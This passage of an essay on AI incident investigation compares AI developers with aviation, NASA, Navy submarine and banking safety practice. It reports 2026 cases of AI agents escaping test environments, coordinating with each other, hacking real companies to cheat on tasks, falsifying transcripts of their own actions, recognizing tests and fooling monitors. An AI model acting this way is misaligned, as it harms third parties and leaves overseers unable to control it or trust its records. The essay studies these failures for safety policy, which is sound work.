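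Airlines and regulators also count the flights that go well. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff used the expected size and flying hours of the fleet to estimate that, without a fix, the 737 MAX would have about fifteen fatal crashes over its lifetime. Even with a good estimate, the agency made a bad decision and left the aircraft flying while Boeing worked on the software.

An international convention also makes the country where an aircraft crashes responsible for the investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can take custody of wreckage and compel testimony. Lawyers may not use its report on the cause in a suit for damages, so companies and crews have less reason to withhold information.

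### Harm without a crash site

Many of the harms AI could do would not produce a visible event like a plane crash. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about their symptoms each week, and about 100 of them put off seeing a doctor and suffer for it. If a new version of the model made this 10 percent more common, the number would rise to about 110. Chance alone would move the weekly count by about ten, so even someone who had the figures could easily miss the increase. It would become clear over a year, but by then the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

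Other harms take time to appear. A programmer who accepts flawed code from a model in March may not discover the flaw until an attacker exploits it the following year, and by then may not remember which model wrote it.

The start of a widespread harm is sometimes easy to identify. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so blatantly that they complained within days, and OpenAI withdrew it. The company later said its tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. Users noticed because the change was abrupt, and they might have missed it if it had been spread over ten updates.

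Aviation can calculate accidents per flight, but AI has no comparable incident rate because nobody knows how many times AI is used. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 233 documented AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55 percent increase. The rate per use may well have fallen even so, and journalists may simply have reported more cases.

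### How much a clean record proves

Developers can also point to a long series of tests without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would produce a record with no failures less than one time in twenty. The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. The true rate may be far lower than 3/n.

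| Clean record | Trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle flights before Challenger | 24 | About 12% |
| Shuttle flights between Challenger and Columbia | 87 | About 3.4% |
| Hypothetical test runs of an AI model | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Before Challenger, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission, pointed out that at this rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Twenty-four safe flights were too few to distinguish that risk from a risk of 1 in 10. In 2011, a NASA study concluded that the risk on those early flights had been about 1 in 10.

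If an AI model completes a thousand test runs without failing, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. At a million uses a day, that rate still allows up to 3,000 failures daily. Testers would need three million clean runs to lower that limit to one failure a day. Aviation regulators have the same difficulty with their one-in-a-billion standard, so engineers calculate failure rates from the reliability of parts.

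The formula assumes that the trials are independent, each has the same chance of failure, they resemble real use, and somebody notices every failure. The shuttle flights did not meet all these conditions. Challenger launched on a much colder morning than any earlier flight, so its risk was not the same as theirs. A count of lost shuttles also leaves out useful evidence, because hot gas had damaged booster seals on several of the 24 safe flights.

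AI tests can fail to meet any of the conditions. If testers run ten scenarios a hundred times each, the result is closer to ten trials than to a thousand. Some real users search for whatever makes a model misbehave and tell others when they find it.

Failures can also go unnoticed. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. METR agreed, and said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But in January an early version of the same model had broken into outside computer systems during a test, and nobody found out until August. It was sensible for METR to consider public use, and a break-in during a test does not refute that argument, but a record can look clean because nobody has searched it thoroughly.

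### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Leading developers regularly discuss it in the system cards they published in 2026. Testers found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial, and could not rule out that models detected this on other occasions without writing it down. Anthropic acknowledges that models do not always put all their reasoning into words.

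A model that can recognize tests undermines the assumption that tests resemble real use. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests but recognizes 900 of them, and would behave well in those whatever it does in real use. Only the other 100 runs are evidence about real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3 percent to 3 percent, or up to 30,000 failures in a million uses. Testers also cannot be sure which 100 runs to count. If the model recognizes every test, the clean record sets no bound, and another thousand such runs would not help.

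A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would outside one. To check, researchers can make scenarios more realistic, or suppress the model's internal signs of recognition, and see whether its behavior changes. These checks are useful but imperfect, since developers can't suppress recognition without knowing what it looks like inside the model.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Several AI failures in 2026 had specific dates, places and victims. The best documented is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it back to May 12, when an agent in training left a note in a shared system for other agents, even though the agents were supposed to work separately.

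In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Agents escaped their isolated environment on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, mainly to look for ways to cheat on the test. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI connected the breach to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

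In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, so press reports that nobody detected the behavior for months are not quite right. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared system. Engineers repaired it, much as NASA's technicians had repaired tiles after foam strikes, and testing resumed on July 7. The leaders who handled the crash did not understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

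OpenAI investigated the incident itself and hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company's report was 37 pages long and the outside one was 91. Both came out on August 26.

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13 and could remove any non-public information. They could not investigate the earlier incidents in training or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They studied the agents'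 behavior, so they did not explain why staff let the run continue on June 27, which is probably where an accident investigator would have begun.

A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong was glad that OpenAI had allowed the inquiry but called the team far too small and its remit far too narrow. METR, which unlike the NTSB depends on an invitation to investigate, acknowledged knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

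Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, argue that no government agency has "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the attack. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a letter from Senator Josh Hawley to OpenAI's chief executive about a planned subcommittee investigation. The letter asks 16 questions, with answers due by October 1. Senators could ask about the decisions METR did not cover, though they would need technical help to judge the answers.

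### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23 and had found three break-ins by the next day. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, the January case, in records that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

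All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In another, it published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped once it concluded they were real. In the January case, Claude broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three victims identified by then, and neither had noticed anything.

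Anthropic first judged these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic changed its mind in September. It now thinks it relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs, and that the models dismissed evidence that the internet was real and recklessly pursued their task.

The company learned this partly by rerunning the incidents. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence it saw and watched what it did. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the harmful package, kept attacking when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped on its own continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. In this respect, investigators can learn more from an AI incident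 than from a crash. Crash investigators can put other pilots in a simulator, but they cannot rerun the flight with the crew who died and one instrument changed.

The reruns also show why counting failures can mislead. The three incidents in the first search involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Yet when Anthropic recreated that kind of situation, with no solution inside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The failure was rare mostly because models seldom faced that situation. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so a clean record on other tests put no useful limit on the failure rate in this one. Even the rerun figures are uncertain, because the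 newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. OpenAI gave METR a narrower remit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute found during its own testing, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

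Meta and Google have published much less. Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had broken into another organization during testing (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, 2026). The company said in a statement that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service (Reuters, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). It blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner (Moon, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, 2026).

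Google confirmed on September 18 that its model Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May, again during tests by Irregular. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google had kept this quiet for months, until The Wall Street Journal reported it. Google said in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) that Gemini had stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it had done no damage. Google also said this was not a case of misalignment, meaning that the model had not acted against its developer's intentions in any deeper sense.

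Google may be right. The forum essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not prove misalignment, and that researchers who have examined worrying behavior closely have mostly found innocent explanations. But Anthropic also began with an innocent explanation and abandoned it after the reruns. A model that stopped once may not stop the next time, and outsiders cannot judge Google's conclusion without knowing whether the company checked.

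### Warning the next crew

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew never heard about it.

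Partly because of that crash, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of mistakes and close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, warns the industry of urgent hazards and publishes the rest for study. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Airlines have a separate duty to notify the NTSB immediately of every accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt.

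The break-ins at Anthropic and Google resemble the two flights near Dulles. Claude broke into outside systems during one of Irregular's exercises in January, more break-ins followed from April, and Gemini did much the same in May. If someone had spotted the first case and told other developers, they could have checked whether their own tests were connected to the internet. A confidential reporting system would not have helped while nobody knew about the break-ins, but it would have given people a reason to look and somewhere to send what they found. METR has made a start with a May report that, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described 44 incidents in which agents at several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

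AI law requires reports on fewer kinds of incident. California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires that someone be hurt or that a catastrophic risk materialize. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue over whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies. Anthropic's four incidents probably do not, since nobody was injured and the company found no attempt at concealment.

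From January 2027, New York's law will allow 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The cybersecurity category fits the attack on Hugging Face better than California's definition does, although the main model involved was never on the market.

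In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) wants Congress to require reporting of incidents during internal training and testing, where all the break-ins described here took place. Carson, who runs an advocacy group for AI regulation, somewhat overstates the case by treating reporting as voluntary despite California's law, but the complaint is fair for most of the 2026 incidents. A report also only starts an inquiry, and neither California nor New York has an equivalent of the NTSB, with staff whose job is to establish the cause.

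### Evidence in place of wreckage

Airlines must protect wreckage, recordings and documents until the NTSB takes charge of them. An investigator of an AI incident would need similar evidence, most of which someone could erase by accident.

| After an air crash | After an AI incident | How it can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | The exact model, with its settings and safeguards | A newer version replaces it |
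| Cockpit voice recording | Complete transcripts, including the model's written reasoning | Staff delete old logs, or an agent alters them |
| Flight data recording | Network and activity logs from every machine involved | Engineers rebuild a damaged system |
| Weather and airport records | A working copy of the test environment | Testers correct the fault that caused the incident |
| Maintenance and training files | Training data and the rewards the model received | Nobody kept a record of which data went into which version |
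| Interviews with crew and controllers | Interviews with staff, and their messages at the time | People leave or forget |

METR's proposal, as summarized by The Decoder, covers much of this list. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search training data for earlier signs of the same behavior. For the deepest inquiries, it would also like to remove parts of the training data and see how the resulting model behaves. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

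Someone has to save the evidence before then. The essay *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends securing logs and recording model and test versions before "a preferred explanation" becomes the official one. Anthropic could revise its first explanation because it still had the transcripts and the models. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped the agents' message board, but its technical report says staff had first preserved the system's storage.

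Transcripts are easier to falsify than flight recorders, which sit in sealed cases that pilots cannot open in flight. Agents in the OpenAI incident tried to work out how to edit or delete records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. A developer needs at least one set of logs that its agents cannot access or change.

Automated review can also miss failures. METR's team relied heavily on AI agents, which it described as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on its own incidents, the monitor missed the worst one because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. People who read none of the original record may repeat the model's mistake.

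### What remains of the difference

For AI agents that break into computers, there is now a single failure to investigate. OpenAI can date the first message to May 12 and the start of the attack on Hugging Face to July 11. A board member can ask the same questions about June 27 that the Columbia board asked about the foam strike on Atlantis.

Outsiders still learn of such failures mostly by luck. The forum essay *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* calls it fortunate that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, since otherwise nobody outside OpenAI would know about its internal failures. Anthropic's search shows that a company can find its own incidents without a complaint from a victim, but it began looking only after OpenAI's announcement. Harms spread thinly over millions of users are as hard to see as before.

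The break-ins are also better evidence about the risk of a catastrophe than BP's injury rates were about the risk of an explosion. They are closer to the foam strikes on shuttle flights before the loss of Columbia, because an agent that escapes its environment, coordinates with hundreds of others and tampers with the record is already doing, on a small scale, much of what people fear from a more capable system.

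The largest feared AI failure differs from a crash because it might leave no chance to find and fix the cause, even with better logs. NASA lost Challenger, redesigned the boosters and flew the shuttle 87 more times before it lost Columbia. If an AI system took control of something vital and people could not take it back, there might be no later version to correct and nobody in a position to investigate. A developer that waits for such a failure to learn which safeguards were missing may be unable to add them afterwards.

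## Which lessons carry over, which change and which fail

A lesson from Columbia, the 737 MAX or Texas City applies directly to an AI developer if it would hold without a settled standard, a regulator or a visible failure. If the lesson depends on one of these, the developer needs a substitute for it, and if none exists, the board should drop the lesson.

| Lesson | What it depends on | Verdict | Form at an AI developer |
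|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | None of the three | Carries over | People who set thresholds and check results answer to someone with no stake in the launch date |
| Authority to stop work | A regulator, to make the stop hold | Changes | A say over training runs, internal use and releases |
| Control of resources | None, but the resources differ | Changes | Computing power, and access to unreleased models and logs |
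| Burden of proof | A settled standard | Changes | A threshold written before the test, with a rule for unclear results |
| Normalization of deviance | A settled standard | Changes | A fresh case after each serious surprise or loosened rule |
| Misleading measures | None of the three | Carries over | The same, with staged failures to test the numbers |
| Pressure on dissenters | None of the three | Carries over | The same, with several private routes to the top |

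None of the seven lessons fails completely, which is unsurprising because they are all general statements about managers and incentives. Some of the methods industry uses to check whether a company follows them fail.

### Independence at banks

The lesson about reporting lines carries over, because a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to discount a warning about any product. But the evidence for that lesson so far comes from hardware that broke at a known moment. Banks are a better test of whether independence helps when harm builds up unseen, because a bank can accumulate bad loans for years while its profits look excellent.

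Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; published in the Journal of Finance in 2013), studied 72 publicly listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used the companies' filings for 1994 to 2009 to build a single index from six signs of a strong risk function. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

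They measured each bank's risk of large losses by averaging the fall in its share price over its worst 5 percent of trading days each year. The average across the sample was 4.7 percent.

Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, better profits and smaller worst-day losses in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, roughly a typical difference between banks, went with worst-day losses about 11 percent smaller. When the researchers compared each bank with itself across the years 1995 to 2010, the figure was 13 percent, which would reduce a 4.7 percent fall to about 4.1 percent.

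That effect is modest, and independence may not have caused all of it. A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous investments. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to isolate the effect of risk management by using changes at other banks of similar size to predict each bank's index. The result held, and they concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not be the whole explanation. Banks with a higher index also seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, but that difference lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled more fully for bank size.

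The researchers also considered whether banks appoint risk managers without real power, merely to satisfy supervisors. Only 40 percent of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all of them did by 2008, so the appointment alone did not offer much protection. A board also cannot copy one item from the index and expect the same benefit. When the researchers tested the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, neither accounted for the full result.

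Every bank in the sample had a government supervisor, so the study can't show what independence would achieve at an AI developer without one. A higher index was associated with better share returns only during the crisis, so a developer that pays for independence should not expect better returns in ordinary years.

### Working beside the people who train the model

Independence can hinder an AI safety team more than it hinders a bank's risk officer. A researcher who wants to know how a model learned to hide its mistakes needs to watch the training, talk to the engineers who chose the data, and get a change into the next run. This need for close contact and the risk that a central team's warnings go unread are serious reasons to put safety researchers in the same teams as everyone else, as OpenAI did in 2026.

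The US Navy's nuclear program seems to support this. Naval Reactors is responsible for every reactor in the fleet, from design to disposal. NASA (2003) examined it and reported that safety was so much a part of everyone's job that a separate safety office was "unnecessary". By then, the program had logged 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

An AI developer that cited Naval Reactors to justify closing its safety team would be copying the least important part of that program. Critical decisions at Naval Reactors need the agreement of every technical manager whose system they affect, not only the program manager's. The director is an admiral with an eight-year term, which is longer than most project schedules. The main contractors earn a fixed fee without bonuses, so they have less to gain from finishing early. The technical specifications draw on more than fifty years of experience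 with a single technology. An AI developer could copy the rules about agreement and tenure fairly quickly, but not the experience.

#### Three signatures on a submarine

SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, separates the roles more visibly. The Navy created it in June 1963, two months after the Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. A pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. During the ship's last shipyard stay, inspectors had tested only as many joints of that type as they could without delaying the ship. They tested 145 of about 3,000 and found that 14 percent of those were substandard.

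After the loss of Columbia, Sullivan (2003) described the Navy's submarine safety program to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A program manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, its schedule and meeting the safety requirements. A separate technical authority writes those requirements, and only it can approve a departure from them. A safety and quality office audits the work. Before sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the technical authority and the safety office present, and any of the three can halt the certification until the problem is resolved. NASA (2002) found the safety program relatively immune to budget pressure, because a submarine cannot go to sea without the certificate.

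This arrangement addresses both objections to independence. The program manager cannot treat safety as another department's business, and the technical authority is hard to ignore because a submarine cannot sail without its agreement. The official who certifies a new submarine also runs submarine purchasing for the Navy, so the final signature can stay with a senior executive as long as that person cannot sign alone. At an AI developer, safety researchers could work with the training team every day while someone outside that team controlled the thresholds and any exceptions to them.

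Unsettled standards did not prevent the Navy from running SUBSAFE. It changed the program's requirements 37 times in the first 11 years, or a little over three times a year, close to the rate at which Anthropic has revised its safety policy. But the Navy's program managers could not change the requirements themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's growth, proposes changes to its policy, although the board has to approve them.

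The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the following forty years it lost one, the Scorpion, which was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program. Submarines also improved in other ways over that time, so SUBSAFE cannot account for the whole decline. *Reflections on safety*, a 2024 essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, recommends SUBSAFE's culture to AI developers and blames the Scorpion's loss on its missing certification. The claim about the Scorpion goes too far, since Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have prevented.

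Discipline slipped even in SUBSAFE, which had no independent office to audit its work for its first 22 years. The Navy added one in 1985, and its audits, together with a review by senior engineers, found that success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. This is probably the best argument that a committed organization still needs a separate check, because the submarine Navy was as committed as any and needed outsiders to notice the problem.

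### Authority to stop a training run

At a nuclear plant, the license backs an engineer's decision to stop work. *§ 450.103 System safety program*, in the online federal code (eCFR), also requires launch operators to maintain a safety organization with clear lines of "approval authority for all public safety decisions". No such rule applies to AI developers in the United States. The nearest substitute is a written board decision on who can stop which work and who can restart it.

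Safety review also has to start earlier for AI than for rockets. A review before launch catches most of the dangers a rocket poses to the public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a review before release would have come too late. An AI safety team therefore needs a say before and during a large training run, before employees start using the model, and before customers do.

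Naval Reactors' representatives at laboratories and shipyards can stop a job, and if one of them shuts down a training reactor, it stays off until the director agrees to restart it. Whoever wants to restart it must explain what went wrong and why the repair is good enough, so the representative doesn't have to win an argument on the spot. An AI developer could similarly let any on-call safety researcher pause a training run and require an executive outside research to approve its resumption. Engineers save the state of a run at regular intervals, so a pause loses hours of expensive computing time but rarely destroys the model.

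Authority granted by a board is still weaker than a license, because the board can withdraw it, perhaps when someone most needs it. If the company has published the rule granting that authority, outsiders at least have a chance of finding out that the board has withdrawn it.

### Computing power, access and time to train a successor

The shuttle program paid for its own safety checks, so it decided how many were done. An AI developer can limit safety work in a similar way without cutting the safety team's budget, by giving the team too little computing power. OpenAI's superalignment team complained of this. A board should ask who sets the safety team's share of computing power and whether the head of research can take it back when a product needs the chips.

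A safety team needs access as much as it needs resources. A guaranteed share of computing power is of little use if the team receives the finished model three days before launch or cannot read the logs of AI agents already in use inside the company. The director of Naval Reactors can ask two laboratories, which together had about 5,500 employees in 2003, for an independent assessment of any technical question. A safety team with money but no access to the newest model could not give its board a comparable assessment.

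Staff departures are harder to fix with money. In the 1990s, the Navy's orders for submarines fell from five a year to one every two years, and by 1998 the command responsible for its ships was losing about 750 engineers annually. NASA reported that the command got permission to exceed its normal limit on engineers so that experienced staff could train newcomers before leaving. It hired about 1,000, for a net gain of 300. Similarly, when the head of an AI safety team resigns, naming a successor does not show that anyone had time to learn the job.

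### What would count as proof

A requirement to show that a system is safe is meaningless until someone decides what evidence would be enough. Aviation regulators have a one-in-a-billion target. An AI developer has to set its own threshold, and should do so before running the test, because afterwards the people setting it will know which threshold would let the model pass.

The threshold should include a rule for unclear results, since many will be unclear. Anthropic's earlier practice is a good example: it added safeguards whenever it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, which kept the burden of proof on the company. Without such a rule, developers will treat an ambiguous result as permission to continue, much as NASA treated the lack of pictures of Columbia's wing.

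SUBSAFE requires a record of every weld, test and inspection. Without those records, the Navy will not certify the submarine, in Sullivan's words, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". An AI developer could apply the same rule to its own tests by treating a test as not done if nobody saved the transcripts or recorded which version of the model produced them.

A threshold cannot cover a danger that nobody has imagined. For that, a developer has to pay attention to surprises.

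### Surprises in place of violations

NASA had a rule against shedding debris, so the Columbia investigators could judge 22 years of foam loss against it. Most of what an AI model does breaks no rule because nobody has written one, but people can still write down what they expect the model to do. *Reflections on safety* quotes Feynman's criticism of NASA for accepting eroded booster seals before Challenger. The erosion was "not what the design expected", and Feynman took that as a warning regardless of the apparent safety margin.

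The note an OpenAI agent left for other agents in May 2026 was a similar departure from the design. Under the shuttle lesson, someone would have had to explain the note before the next run, and the lack of harm last time would not have counted as an explanation.

AI models behave unexpectedly so often that a company investigating every surprise would have no time for other work. It could require investigations only for surprises related to a few serious hazards, such as agents leaving their test environment, altering records or avoiding a monitor.

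When an AI developer loosens a rule in its safety framework, the change should have reasons and limits, as a waiver on a rocket valve does, including a date for review. Amending a rule can be reasonable. Naval Reactors normally refuses waivers, but when a request has merit, the original requirement was often too narrow, so the organization rewrites it. The people who rewrite a rule should not be the ones trying to meet a deadline.

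### Numbers that describe the wrong hazard

An AI developer could make the same mistake BP made with its injury rate. A plausible equivalent is the rate at which a chatbot refuses harmful requests. The company can count millions of refusals, improve the rate every quarter and reward people for it, but the rate is a very poor guide to whether an agent with access to the company's computers would try to escape.

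A safety measure is a poor guide to the worst hazard if it would stay the same when the safeguard against that hazard failed. BP's injury rate, for example, would not have changed if every alarm on the distillation tower had failed. An AI developer can often check its measures by experiment. It can build a sealed copy of its systems, instruct an agent to try to escape, and see which measures change. Refineries can test their alarms in a similar way, but they cannot stage an explosion to see how their measures respond.

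### Making disagreement ordinary

Some NASA engineers feared ridicule and some Boeing employees feared retaliation. Such fears can arise without a regulator or a crash, so they can also affect staff at AI developers, who can have more to lose because much of their pay may be in shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers let the company cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticize it. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public and said it had never enforced them.

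Naval Reactors tries to make disagreement routine so that it takes less courage. According to NASA, about 40 people report directly to the director, and the heads of field offices and contractors speak to the director privately at least every two weeks. A manager who hears no objection to a proposal is supposed to look for one. Naval officers at headquarters wear civilian clothes so that a junior officer can argue with a captain who knows less about metals.

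An AI developer could adopt most of this in a month. Open argument on a company's internal message boards is not quite a substitute, because a director can ignore posts but has to take a private call scheduled every fortnight.

### Measures to drop

Several familiar signs of a healthy safety office have no useful AI version:

- The number of inspectors. It shows how much checking a company can do when each inspector covers a known amount of hardware. Safety researchers do not get through a fixed number of questions a year, and one of them may find what fifty others missed, so "our safety staff has doubled" tells a board very little.
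- Completed checklists. They show that people did the tasks somebody had thought of. With a new model, the worst danger may not be on the list.
- Time since the last accident. A clean record means little while failures can go unnoticed.
- The number of waivers, at any company that can amend its own rules.

A failure rate calculated from the reliability of parts also has to go, as it already does for ordinary software.

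### When borrowed rules become a ritual

The main objection to applying these precedents to AI developers comes from a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *High Reliability Orgs and AI Companies*, who warns that ill-fitting procedures lead to normalization of deviance. The commenter expects the same where an organization cannot simulate the failures its practices are supposed to prevent, and fears that much of what people do in the name of safety will be symbolic.

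One reason to expect this, given in the post, is that reactor operators and air traffic controllers do roughly the same thing every day and soon find out if they have done it badly, while AI researchers often don't. The post also mentions a hospital program that reported cutting serious safety events to zero over nine years, a result its author found hard to believe. The commenter thinks hospitals may have nearly eliminated a few easily counted errors while their overall error rate remains high. A secondhand account of a laboratory that handled dangerous viruses is more worrying, because the hazard there was obvious. In it, staff who had completed a month of safety training and an exam still put off replacing the filters on their protective suits because nothing bad had happened so far.

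Systems safety engineers, who study how whole systems of people and machines fail, agree with much of this. Nancy Leveson's school of safety engineering considers a paperwork culture typical of organizations that have accidents. In such a culture, a group that has little contact with the designers writes most of the safety documents, which then have little effect on the design. The engineers reply that their own method starts from the outcomes they want to prevent and is not a set of checklists. They often ask how a system would fail if it followed an instruction in the narrowest and least helpful way. AI researchers study the same problem, which they call specification gaming, so at least this part of the method fits AI.

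AI developers could also limit the scope of the rules they borrow, as SUBSAFE does. It covers only flooding and the ability to recover from it, while other programs cover fire, weapons and reactors. A developer could start with one hazard, such as agents escaping from a test environment, and add another only after the rules for the first had changed some decisions.

The engineers' reply is convincing about the method but less convincing about the people who would use it. Practitioners admit that many colleagues underestimate how new AI's problems are and expect existing frameworks to transfer without difficulty. No AI developer has yet used the full method for long enough to show that it works at an AI company.

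The objection succeeds against the checklists and most of the counting. It also threatens two lessons as adapted to AI, because a vaguely worded threshold will become a form that everyone signs, and a log of every surprise will go unread. The objection is weak against independent reporting lines, protected computing power and private channels to top leadership, because none of these adds a procedure to researchers' work. The commenter also accepts the aviation lesson that junior crew members are often too timid to correct a captain.

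Authority to stop work could easily become symbolic, since an unused power looks the same on paper as one that works. But AI developers are unusually well placed to meet the commenter's condition about simulating failures. A company can insert signs of an escape into a training run without warning the staff on duty, and time how long someone takes to pause the run. Naval Reactors does something similar when it audits a site's radiation drills, and it also judges whether the site's own evaluators noticed the mistakes. In the real case Robinson described at OpenAI, pausing the run took two and a half hours.

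## Try the test on OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The usual mistake in comparing an AI developer with NASA or BP is to look only at organizations that had disasters. NASA, Boeing and BP became precedents because people died and investigators then found weakened checks in their records. Other organizations have also weakened their checks, but nobody has searched their records because no disaster followed.

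Studying only disasters can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that over a decade 200 companies weaken their safety offices and 10 of them have a disaster, while 800 companies leave theirs alone and 5 of them do. Two thirds of the disasters follow a weakened safety office, yet 95 percent of the companies that weaken theirs have no disaster. Their risk is still eight times as high as that of the other companies (5 percent against about 0.6 percent), but nobody could work out either percentage from the 15 disasters alone.

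After NASA handed most shuttle operations to United Space Alliance in 1996, it flew more than thirty missions safely before it lost Columbia. Ellul and Yerramilli avoided the problem in banking by studying 72 banks, including those that came through the crisis comfortably. Nobody can do the same for frontier developers, because there are too few of them and none has had a catastrophe.

### What a fair comparison needs

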